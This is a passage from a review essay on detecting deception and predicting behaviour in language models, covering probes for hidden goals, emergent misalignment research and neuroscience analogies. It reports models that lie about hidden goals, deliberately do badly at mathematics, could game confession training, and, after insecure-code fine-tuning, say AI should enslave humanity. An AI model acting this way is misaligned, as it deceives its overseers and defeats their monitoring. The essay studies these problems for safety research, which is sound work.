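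They also tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. The large probe's median AUROC was 0.908, while Cooney and colleagues' two probes each scored about 0.75 on the models those researchers had trained to lie. In one comparison, two models denied having a particular goal, but only one had it. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which nobody could have done from the transcripts alone.

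One of the eight models steers business customers toward a fictional company but behaves normally with free users. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to business customers but only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. They offer a similar explanation for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics, on which the probe's score rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior. They may be right, and another tool for reading activations supports them. But researchers who explain a probe's failures by saying that the model didn't hold the belief need independent evidence of what it did believe.

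A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-positive rates that monitoring requires. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of cases at a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but only 18.9 percent at a rate of 1 percent. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a detector that matched the probe's performance at the 2 percent rate would raise about 35 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. The transcripts came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts. The result therefore can't show what Gemini represented.

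Probes often do worse on kinds of deception that differ from their training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance. Picking the best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. Monitoring may therefore require several probes, chosen for the expected kinds of deception.

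### Questioning the model

Some of the best results in detecting deception need no access to activations. After a model denied its hidden goal, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked it whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913, slightly better than the large probe's. A complete input-output table would include these probabilities, so a model's outputs can reveal a lie even when its text does not. In the tests with secret side tasks, however, the best probes detected more deception than this method did.

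One indirect form of cross-questioning is to ask a model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and look for a pattern in the probabilities of its answers. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, this method's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on models prompted to lie and 0.50 on models trained to lie. It also did poorly when a model got the secret about the user's gender from a prompt instead of from training, so training was not the only cause of the failure.

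Another approach is to compare a system's answers in similar situations. Suppose thieves make ten attempts to put a fake picture in front of the vault's camera, taking 1 second on the first, half a second on the second, and so on, until the tenth picture goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft on each of the first nine and a safe diamond on the tenth. A tester could notice this change without being able to see the tenth theft. The approach works only if the tester can tell which situations are similar, and a more sophisticated simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent.

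Cooney and colleagues also suggest using reinforcement learning to train a model to confess when asked whether it lied. Such training might make the model more forthcoming in general, but the reward can depend only on lies that the grader knows about. The model could therefore earn the reward by admitting only the lies it expects the grader to discover, which is the human simulator's strategy applied to the model's own conduct. To test for this, developers could set up lies that they know about but the training grader would have missed, and check whether the model admits them.

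## Predicting behavior on new kinds of input from learned features

A deception probe reads a model's activations on the conversation being checked. Developers would also like to predict how a model will handle kinds of input that were not in its training data. Training accuracy is often not enough to predict this, because several rules can fit the same training data and still disagree on other inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, and the CoinRun agents are an example. Two networks with the same architecture, data and accuracy may learn different rules just because they started from different random weights. But if the two rules produce different activations on familiar inputs, researchers might be able to find out which one a network has learned before anyone tries it on new kinds of input.

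### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this idea on 270 small transformers. Each network read a string of up to 40 parentheses and classified it as valid or invalid. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules for a valid string are

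counting: o(n) = c(n),

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

The nesting rule adds that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree:

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | Valid | Valid | Yes |
|)()) | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
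|)(() | Valid | Invalid | No |

The third symbol of the last string has no opening parenthesis to match, though the totals are equal.

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay, initial weights and order of training data. All of them reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings for which the rules give different answers, 66 networks classified every string as valid, as the counting rule requires, while 28 classified at least 90 percent as invalid. Another 18 classified strings by their first symbol, accepting any that began with an opening parenthesis, a rule that would have failed on the training data. Changing only the initial weights, or only the order of the data, could shift a network's score on these strings by more than 90 percentage points.

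Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule in the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information each position takes from earlier ones. A head gives each earlier symbol a weight, and they examined the weights at the end of the string, where the network outputs its classification. They called a symbol a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones at that point. In "())())", the third, fifth and sixth symbols are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other symbol, or if it gives every violation less weight than every other symbol. They labeled a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contain both violations and other symbols.

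Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96 percent mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32 percent of the networks that mostly followed the rule didn't have one. One-layer networks never had hierarchical heads and never learned the rule.

Researchers who know how a network was trained may not need to examine its internals. Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 of the networks and tested them on the other 120. A predictor that used the hierarchical heads had an AUROC of 0.85, but one that used only depth, number of heads and weight decay reached 0.95. When the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the first group, the hierarchical heads predicted better. Their AUROC was 0.73, while the training settings fell to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.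 The method is only a proof of concept, because anyone who knows both candidate rules can find out which one a network follows by giving it a few strings like "())(()".

Li and colleagues also studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct output is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different outputs for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

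In 59 of the models, at least one head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main-clause auxiliary on familiar sentences. About 76 percent of these models mostly followed the main-clause rule on the new sentences. The published precision and recall imply that about 40 percent of the other 20 models also mostly followed it, so having such a head is useful but far from decisive evidence that a model will follow the rule.

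It's also unclear what such a head responds to. In the familiar sentences, the main-clause auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that picks out first auxiliaries would show the same pattern. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with an imagined translation model whose training data include no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. If one of its neurons responds to the male doctors, nobody can tell from the training data whether it encodes "doctor" or "male". Underspecification therefore limits what researchers can conclude about features as well as behavior.

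### Heads that work against the rule they predict

A head can predict a rule without helping to carry it out. To test whether the heads helped, Li and colleagues made every head in a network give equal weight to all earlier symbols, which removes any violation tracking, and measured the network's accuracy again.

Li and colleagues distinguished two main types of hierarchical head. A violation-detecting head always gives violations more weight than other symbols. A sign-matching head does so only when the last symbol of the string is itself a violation, and otherwise gives violations less weight. Both types were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. Flattening the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the rule less, as one would expect, but it made networks with sign-matching heads follow it more. The sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a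 network would follow the rule, even though they interfered with it. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on the new strings. About a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to detecting violations on new ones. A forecaster would have only the behavior on familiar strings, and when the researchers sorted heads by that, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. So most of the heads behind the forecasts may well have supported the rule.

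In the question-formation models, flattening the attention of the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. If information counts as represented only when later computation uses it, these heads are poor evidence that the models represent the main-clause auxiliary. But the parentheses networks show why such a small effect is hard to interpret. Flattening all their attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but often greatly changed their behavior on new strings. A network may have backup mechanisms that work only on familiar inputs.

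### Predicting which answers are correct

Causal role mattered more in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), where the goal was to predict whether a language model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is correct. The team worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: identifying who receives something in a short story, checking whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction.

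In the first task, the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Earlier research found that models solve this task by tracking whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues searched for the part of the activations that encodes this variable, using only familiar prompts. They looked for a part that, when copied from one prompt's run into another's, changes the answer as a change in the variable should.

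Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses that part of the activations to check a new answer:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activations that encode the position. If the model answers "Mary", the position should be "first".
2. Choose a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "Anna and Paul went to the park, and Anna threw a ball to". The answer is "Paul", the second name.
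3. Copy the recorded activations into the model's run on this familiar prompt. If they clearly encode "first", the model should now answer "Anna".
4. Repeat this with several familiar prompts. The more reliably the expected name appears, the more likely it is that the original answer was correct.

The method assumes that answers the model reaches by its usual route are more often right. It can therefore miss errors where the model clearly encodes the wrong position and answers accordingly, because the swaps would still give the expected names.

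The second method, value probing, takes less compute. A linear classifier learns to predict "first" or "second" from the same activations on familiar prompts. For a new prompt, the score is the higher of the classifier's two probabilities. A low score means the activations lie between those typical of the two values or don't resemble either.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own output probabilities and with linear probes trained to predict correctness from other activations, such as those at the last token of the prompt. They changed the prompts in two ways for each task, for example by adding typos or using names from another language. Across these ten settings, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84 percent over the earlier methods and was the best method in eight. Value probing usually did worse.

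On the price task, the methods' performance on familiar prompts poorly predicted their performance on changed ones. The last-token probe scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency format changed, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had evidently learned something that correlated with correct answers in familiar prompts but not after the format changed.

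But a causal role isn't enough for good prediction. Huang and colleagues found activations in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them equally well whether or not it later makes a mistake. To use their approach, researchers must also work out beforehand which variable the model uses. For exam questions that range from law to algebra, they know little beyond how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On these questions, output probabilities did slightly better than counterfactual simulation when the prompts were familiar, scoring 0.810 against 0.785.

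The two studies predicted different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether a predictive feature has to be causal. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole network follows, after seeing many networks with similar training. Any reliable by-product of learning the rule is enough for that. Huang and colleagues predicted single answers from one network after its inputs had changed, and such a change can easily break the link between a by-product and a correct answer. So prediction doesn't require causal features, but Huang and colleagues' results give some reason to trust causal features more when conditions change.

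### Emergent misalignment

In both studies, the researchers knew which behaviors were possible before they looked inside the models. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of misconduct makes a model misbehave much more broadly, came as a surprise. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *人工知能*, Nature Asia's summary of the paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time and gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model responded that AI should enslave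 humanity.

Betley and colleagues discovered this by asking the model questions, and they narrowed down the cause with further behavioral experiments. Their original 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reported that the effect disappeared if the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore did not cause the effect, and what it implied about the assistant's intentions probably mattered. When they trained models to write insecure code only after a trigger, the models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

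In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause. They first showed that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance has the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. Next, they used a sparse autoencoder to find about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o's activations. They compared the model's activations on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the activations, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

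They named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because this makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss. The model then also imitates the character's other habits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four character traits within the first 0.22 percent of the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open model, which fits this account.

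Even if such features exist before fine-tuning, a list of them wouldn't have been enough to predict emergent misalignment. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Someone would also have had to work out that training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character. Wang and colleagues identified that character's feature only after the misbehavior was known, using questions chosen to elicit that misbehavior, so at first they could use the feature to explain the generalization but had not used it to predict it.

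Wang and colleagues did find two cases in which the toxic persona feature gave an early warning, becoming more active while the model still scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test. In the first, the increase was already noticeable when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad. The misalignment score began to rise at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. In the second, the model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and other tests found that it had become more deceptive. The second case is more impressive because the feature signaled a kind of misconduct that the researchers had not used to select it.

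Later papers disagree about how stable the internal signs of emergent misalignment are. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their importance to the misalignment and found that three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that small changes to the training data could greatly change the misalignment, and that internal signals did not reliably coincide with its onset.

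A single score may also hide which misaligned behaviors a model shows. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) tracked eight misaligned behaviors across 8 models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates often had very different mixtures of behaviors. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts. A forecaster who monitored only that feature could miss a model that had started to give false answers.

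### Forecasts from outputs and from activations

Betley and colleagues want a science that can predict when training will misalign a model. The most accurate forecasts so far use only behavior. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the same trait appeared in others, such as do-it-yourself advice. If p is the rate in the training domain and q the rate in the other domain, then approximately

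Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 percent of the time should give unsafe do-it-yourself advice about 31 percent of the time. If its rate for medical advice is 84 percent, its rate for do-it-yourself advice should be about 54 percent.

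For each pair of domains, models from different families fell close to the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line without one of the models and then predicted that model's rates, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 would be perfect. But they had to measure models in both domains to fit the line, so it can be used to predict a new model's behavior only in a domain that someone has already thought to test.

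The line did depend on which part of the network they trained. When they trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope β for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the last three. The slope generally fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones, even though steering was most effective at middle layers. If a persona feature in the middle of the network were responsible for the spread, one might expect the slope to be steepest when the middle layers were trained. Knowing where a feature has its strongest effect therefore didn't explain how far the behavior spread.

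Internal methods might still have an advantage before training begins. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) detects side effects by comparing features before and after fine-tuning, which requires the fine-tuned model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement. They averaged a model's activations over the proposed training data, added a multiple of this average to the activations on test questions, and checked how the answers changed. Their datasets looked harmless but carried hidden preferences, as in subliminal learning. Keyword searches and a language model that read the data detected nothing.

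| Preference in Qwen3-14B | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Three of the four forecasts have the right direction, but the one for Reagan is far too low and the one for New York is badly wrong. The researchers also chose the multiple that gave the best result in each case, which a forecaster couldn't do without knowing the outcome. On the data behind emergent misalignment, the method forecast almost the same rate of unsafe answers for secure code (45.05 percent) as for insecure code (44.85 percent). The method is promising for data whose effects nobody can see by reading it, but it doesn't yet predict them reliably.

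The most direct comparison between internal and behavioral evidence favors the behavioral evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviors from ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

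Another AI model, the predictor, then saw a conversation and a proposed edit and had to judge whether the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also use one of three tools for reading the target model's activations, either sparse autoencoders or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. Predictors with any of these tools did no better than predictors that saw only the conversation, both for the two models that Karvonen and colleagues studied and for predictors from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the output of one language-based tool identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6 percent of the cases where it was the cause.

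The same kinds of tools have helped find behaviors that researchers planted by narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves obvious signs. The sign is often a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Success with planted behaviors may therefore exaggerate how well the tools would work on natural ones. On the other hand, Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors only read activations, because changing them would come too close to running the experiment, so their result doesn't count against methods that change activations, such as counterfactual simulation.

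None of these methods has been tested on the systems that developers worry about most. The largest of the parentheses networks had about 150,000 parameters, and Huang and colleagues' main model had 8 billion. GPT-4o was a leading model when Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied it, but today's leading models are far more capable. Most of the predicted outputs were also short, such as a classification or a reply to a single question. An agent that works for hours affects its own later inputs, so a forecast that gets one early action wrong may be wrong about everything after it.

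The researchers also chose nearly all the new inputs themselves and knew what kind of change to look for. To test whether a model's internals can be used to predict a change nobody anticipated, one team could record predictions based on the model's activations while another records predictions based on its behavior. A third team would then design the situations that test both sets of predictions.

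## What neuroscience found when it tried to recover mechanisms

Neuroscientists have been trying to infer mechanisms from recordings for much longer than deep learning researchers have. One of their main methods is system identification, which means building a model of a system from measurements of it. In a typical study, researchers show an animal some stimuli x, record the responses y of some of its neurons, and look for the parameters θ of a model f that minimize

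Σ (f(x; θ) − y)²,

where the sum runs over the recordings. For someone who only wants predictions, a low error on new stimuli is enough. But neuroscientists usually also want the parts of the model to match the parts of the brain, so that a connection in the model corresponds to a real synapse.

A low error doesn't guarantee such a match, even in a tiny circuit. Suppose a neuron's output is max(0, x − 1), where x is the strength of a stimulus. One circuit produces this output through a hidden neuron that the stimulus excites. Another uses a hidden neuron that the stimulus inhibits, along with a direct connection from the stimulus to the output:

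max(0, x − 1) = max(0, 1 − x) + x − 1.

The two circuits respond identically to every stimulus, but an anatomist who knows that the synapse is excitatory can rule out the second. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet et al., 2021) proved that for one class of simple circuits, this kind of knowledge is enough to recover the connection strengths, up to reordering and rescaling. In simulated circuits modeled on the retina, the paper's method recovered most of the connections when the researchers specified which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory, but failed without that information.

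### A microprocessor as a test animal

Neuroscience methods are hard to check on a real brain because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tested popular neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built an exact simulator. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up three video games and recorded every transistor.

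Engineers explain this chip in terms of modules. Registers store numbers, an arithmetic unit adds them, and a decoder turns each instruction into signals that control the other modules. A good method should lead toward an explanation like this.

Neuroscientists often study a brain area by damaging it and observing which abilities the animal loses. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damaging any of 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 transistors were necessary for exactly one game. A researcher who called some of these "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, because they do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and their importance for one game would probably not carry over to other games.

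Jonas and Kording also measured tuning curves for the transistors. In neuroscience, these curves show how a neuron's activity varies with some property of a stimulus. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. None of the five transistors they examined has a direct role in setting brightness. The relationship probably arose because both brightness and transistor activity differed between stages of the game.

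Other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread:

| Method | Finding | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Correlating pairs of transistors | Most pairs seem almost independent | Larger groups are strongly coordinated |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
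| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Two parts of the decoder communicate | They work independently |
| Summarizing all activity with six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock | This explains little about how the chip computes |

Some of the results were correct. The fourth method, Granger causality, showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But someone who didn't already understand the chip couldn't have told the correct findings from the false ones.

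One objection is that a chip is a poor model of a brain. People designed the chip, its parts are identical, and it behaves the same way every time, while a brain evolved, has hundreds of types of neuron and does far more in parallel. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that most of them should make the chip easier to analyze. They concede that tuning curves may suit brains better, because brain areas seem to be more specialized. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that any particular finding about the brain is wrong, but much stronger evidence that complete recordings and precise damage don't by themselves produce understanding, since Jonas and Kording had both.

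They also point out that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. A game requires many operations at once, so its failure to start doesn't show which operation a transistor supports.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers can't interpret a neural circuit until they have carefully worked out what the animal is doing and broken the behavior into its component processes. Showing that a circuit is necessary for a behavior, or that stimulating it is sufficient to produce the behavior, identifies a cause but doesn't explain what the circuit computes. They draw on Marr, who compared studying only neurons to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. On this view, behavioral research comes first because it supplies the hypotheses that researchers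 then test inside the brain. The chip fits their argument because nobody would look for an adder in it without first knowing that it adds.

### Similar activity from different circuits

Even if researchers know exactly what a circuit does, many different mechanisms may be able to do it. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied a small circuit in the lobster's stomach in which three groups of neurons fire rhythmically in a fixed order. Their simplified model has seven synapses and one neuron for each group. They tried every combination of five or six strengths for each synapse and five or six versions of each neuron, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

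About 20 percent of these circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each neuron's bursts. Of the total, 452,516 circuits (2.2 percent) fell within the normal range on all 15. These circuits included every combination of the neuron models, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the greatest strength tested. Even among circuits that differed by less than 10 percent on every measure, most synapses covered the whole range of strengths.

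This ambiguity exists even though the 15 measures describe the activity of all three neurons, not just the circuit's final output. The activity still revealed some facts about the mechanism. One synapse was almost always weak in the successful circuits, as it is in real lobsters, and the rhythm's speed depended mostly on which version of the pacemaker neuron the circuit contained.

Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how much real circuits vary. This is a fair criticism of conclusions about lobsters, since animals might use only a small share of the circuits that would work. But the simulations do show that a circuit with the right activity may not be the lobster's.

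Testing under more varied conditions can narrow the choice of models. Prinz and colleagues suggest also requiring models to respond correctly to chemicals that alter the rhythm in living animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that disturbing seemingly identical circuits can expose their differences. For example, injecting current into a rhythmic circuit shifts its timing, and the size of the shift can reveal how strongly particular neurons are connected.

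### Good predictions from the wrong model

Neuroscientists often compare the brain's visual system with artificial networks that recognize images. They fit a linear map from a network's activations to the recorded responses of neurons, then rank networks by how well the map predicts responses to other images. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that very different networks get almost the same score. In three of the four areas of monkey visual cortex they examined, the networks' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

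Han and colleagues tested whether such a ranking can identify the right architecture by replacing the brain with networks whose architecture they knew. The six candidates included the correct architecture, usually trained from a different random start. It got the highest score for most layers, but a wrong architecture scored higher for several layers in three of the target networks. When the target was ResNet18, which processes an image in a single pass, the top scorer was sometimes CORnet-S, which feeds activations back into itself. A neuroscientist with that result would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback connections.

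Another common measure, which compares how similar the activations are for each pair of images, ranked the right architecture first every time. The margin was wider when Han and colleagues used all the units in a layer instead of a sample of 3,000. Identification was also easier with more realistic images than with images of texture and noise. But these tests were unusually favorable because the candidates included the target's own architecture, and in practice no candidate has the same architecture as the brain. When Han and colleagues left out the target's architecture, they often couldn't tell whether the target was a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring parts of an image, or a transformer, which can combine information from anywhere in the image.

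Recording only some of the neurons causes a further problem when researchers study how activity changes over time. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that keep a running total of their input. The first is a line attractor, in which feedback sustains a pattern of activity, so the total stays constant until more input arrives. The second is a chain that preserves the total by passing signals from one stage to the next, without feedback.

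Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a model with five internal variables. The fit was excellent for both circuits, but both fitted models were line attractors. To see why, suppose that a neuron's activity fades with a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds. A pattern that feeds back on itself with strength λ fades with the time constant

τ/(1 − λ),

which is a full second if λ is 0.99. A chain without feedback needs about 100 stages to remember for that long, and one with five stages remembers for only about 50 milliseconds. A model with five variables can therefore fit the slow activity only by using feedback. In a simplified linear setting, Qian and colleagues show that recording every neuron for long enough would recover the true connections.

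Even complete recordings can lead to a wrong model if the stimuli are too similar. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that responds to moving stripes. They recorded the visual input and all 36 units of the circuit they wanted to model. A language model wrote and revised hundreds of programs to predict the units' activity, guided by how well each program did on three patterns of motion. The researchers kept a fourth pattern for a final test.

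They ran the search twice. The second time, they also supplied information about the circuit's organization, including which connections exist but not how strong they are. Activity runs from 0 to 1, and the last column measures how far the influence of each unit on the others differs from the true circuit:

| Best program | Error on familiar patterns | Error on the new pattern | Error in connections |
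|---|---|---|---|
| Without wiring information | 0.00005 | 0.13995 | 8.33 |
| With wiring information | 0.00001 | 0.00027 | 0.26 |

The program without wiring information was nearly perfect on familiar patterns and failed on the new one. The true circuit calculates the activity of one group of units from an earlier stage of visual processing. The program instead predicted much of that group's activity from the group itself, which worked as long as the patterns of motion were familiar. This program was an unusually bad case. The median error on the new pattern for the top 50 programs in the same search was 0.00833, still almost 28 times the median for the search with wiring information. The program with wiring information also had the lower error on familiar patterns, so comparing those errors would have identified the better program. But the other program's low error on those patterns didn't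 reveal that its mechanism was wrong.

Researchers can also reject the right mechanism if they leave out its inputs. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the visual input from the true circuit, it predicted less accurately than a baseline that assumed each unit would stay at its recent average.

A model may also contain the right variables but the wrong rules for updating them. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) simulated a neuron with the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Three hidden variables in these equations control how easily ions flow through the cell's membrane. Each moves toward a target that depends on the voltage, at a speed set by a time constant τ. Zang and colleagues trained a model on current and voltage alone, then fitted a decoder to read the hidden variables from the model's internal state and the voltage.

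In experiments with controlled voltage, the decoder read the fastest variable, m, with an R² above 0.99, but the rate at which m changed in the model disagreed with the true equations. One reason is that an error of e in m adds −e/τ to the error in its rate of change. If e is 0.01 and τ is 0.1 milliseconds, that contribution has a magnitude of 0.1 per millisecond, which is large for a variable that runs from 0 to 1. The high R² is also less impressive than it seems, because voltage alone gave 0.976. The test checks the model and the decoder together, so the disagreement may come partly from the decoder. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who probes language models, because reading a variable accurately doesn't show that the network updates it by the expected rule.

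### Starting from the wiring diagram

The best evidence that knowing a real brain's wiring helps to explain how it works comes from the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model from the fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect and through how many synapses. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 free parameters, because neurons of the same type share their properties.

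Lappalainen and colleagues set these parameters by training the model to detect motion in video clips, rather than by fitting it to recordings of neurons. They chose this task because this part of the fly's brain is known for detecting motion. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten that did best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. The median of the ten models correctly predicted whether cells respond more to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors.

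The full result required both the wiring and the task. Models with the real wiring but random values for the other parameters predicted responses to brightness well but responses to the direction of motion poorly. Models trained on the task with only the connections between cell types, not between individual neurons, also did poorly. This supports Krakauer and colleagues' view, because Lappalainen and colleagues had to know what the circuit was for. The method will be harder to use on brain areas whose task can't be stated as clearly.

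Another approach combines the wiring with recordings. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied simulated networks in which the connections are known but the properties of the neurons are not. They found that the wiring alone often leaves a network's activity largely undetermined, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can be enough to predict the rest. Knowing the connectome can therefore greatly reduce the number of neurons that must be recorded.

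### What changes for artificial networks

Several of these obstacles disappear when the system is an artificial network. Researchers can record every unit without noise, so they avoid the partial recording that led to errors in Qian and colleagues' models. They also know every connection and its exact strength, far more than the fly's connectome provides. They can run the network itself instead of fitting a second model to predict its activity, and they can alter any activation.

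But Jonas and Kording had all these advantages with the chip. They knew every transistor and connection and could damage any part, yet their methods didn't lead them to the registers and the adder. Someone who studies a language model also has to find the right level of description, and has no engineer's diagram to check it against. A language model is easier to study in one respect, because anyone can write a prompt that asks it to add two numbers, while Jonas and Kording used only three games and didn't write programs that isolate one operation. But even a simple prompt may activate many processes besides the one of interest.

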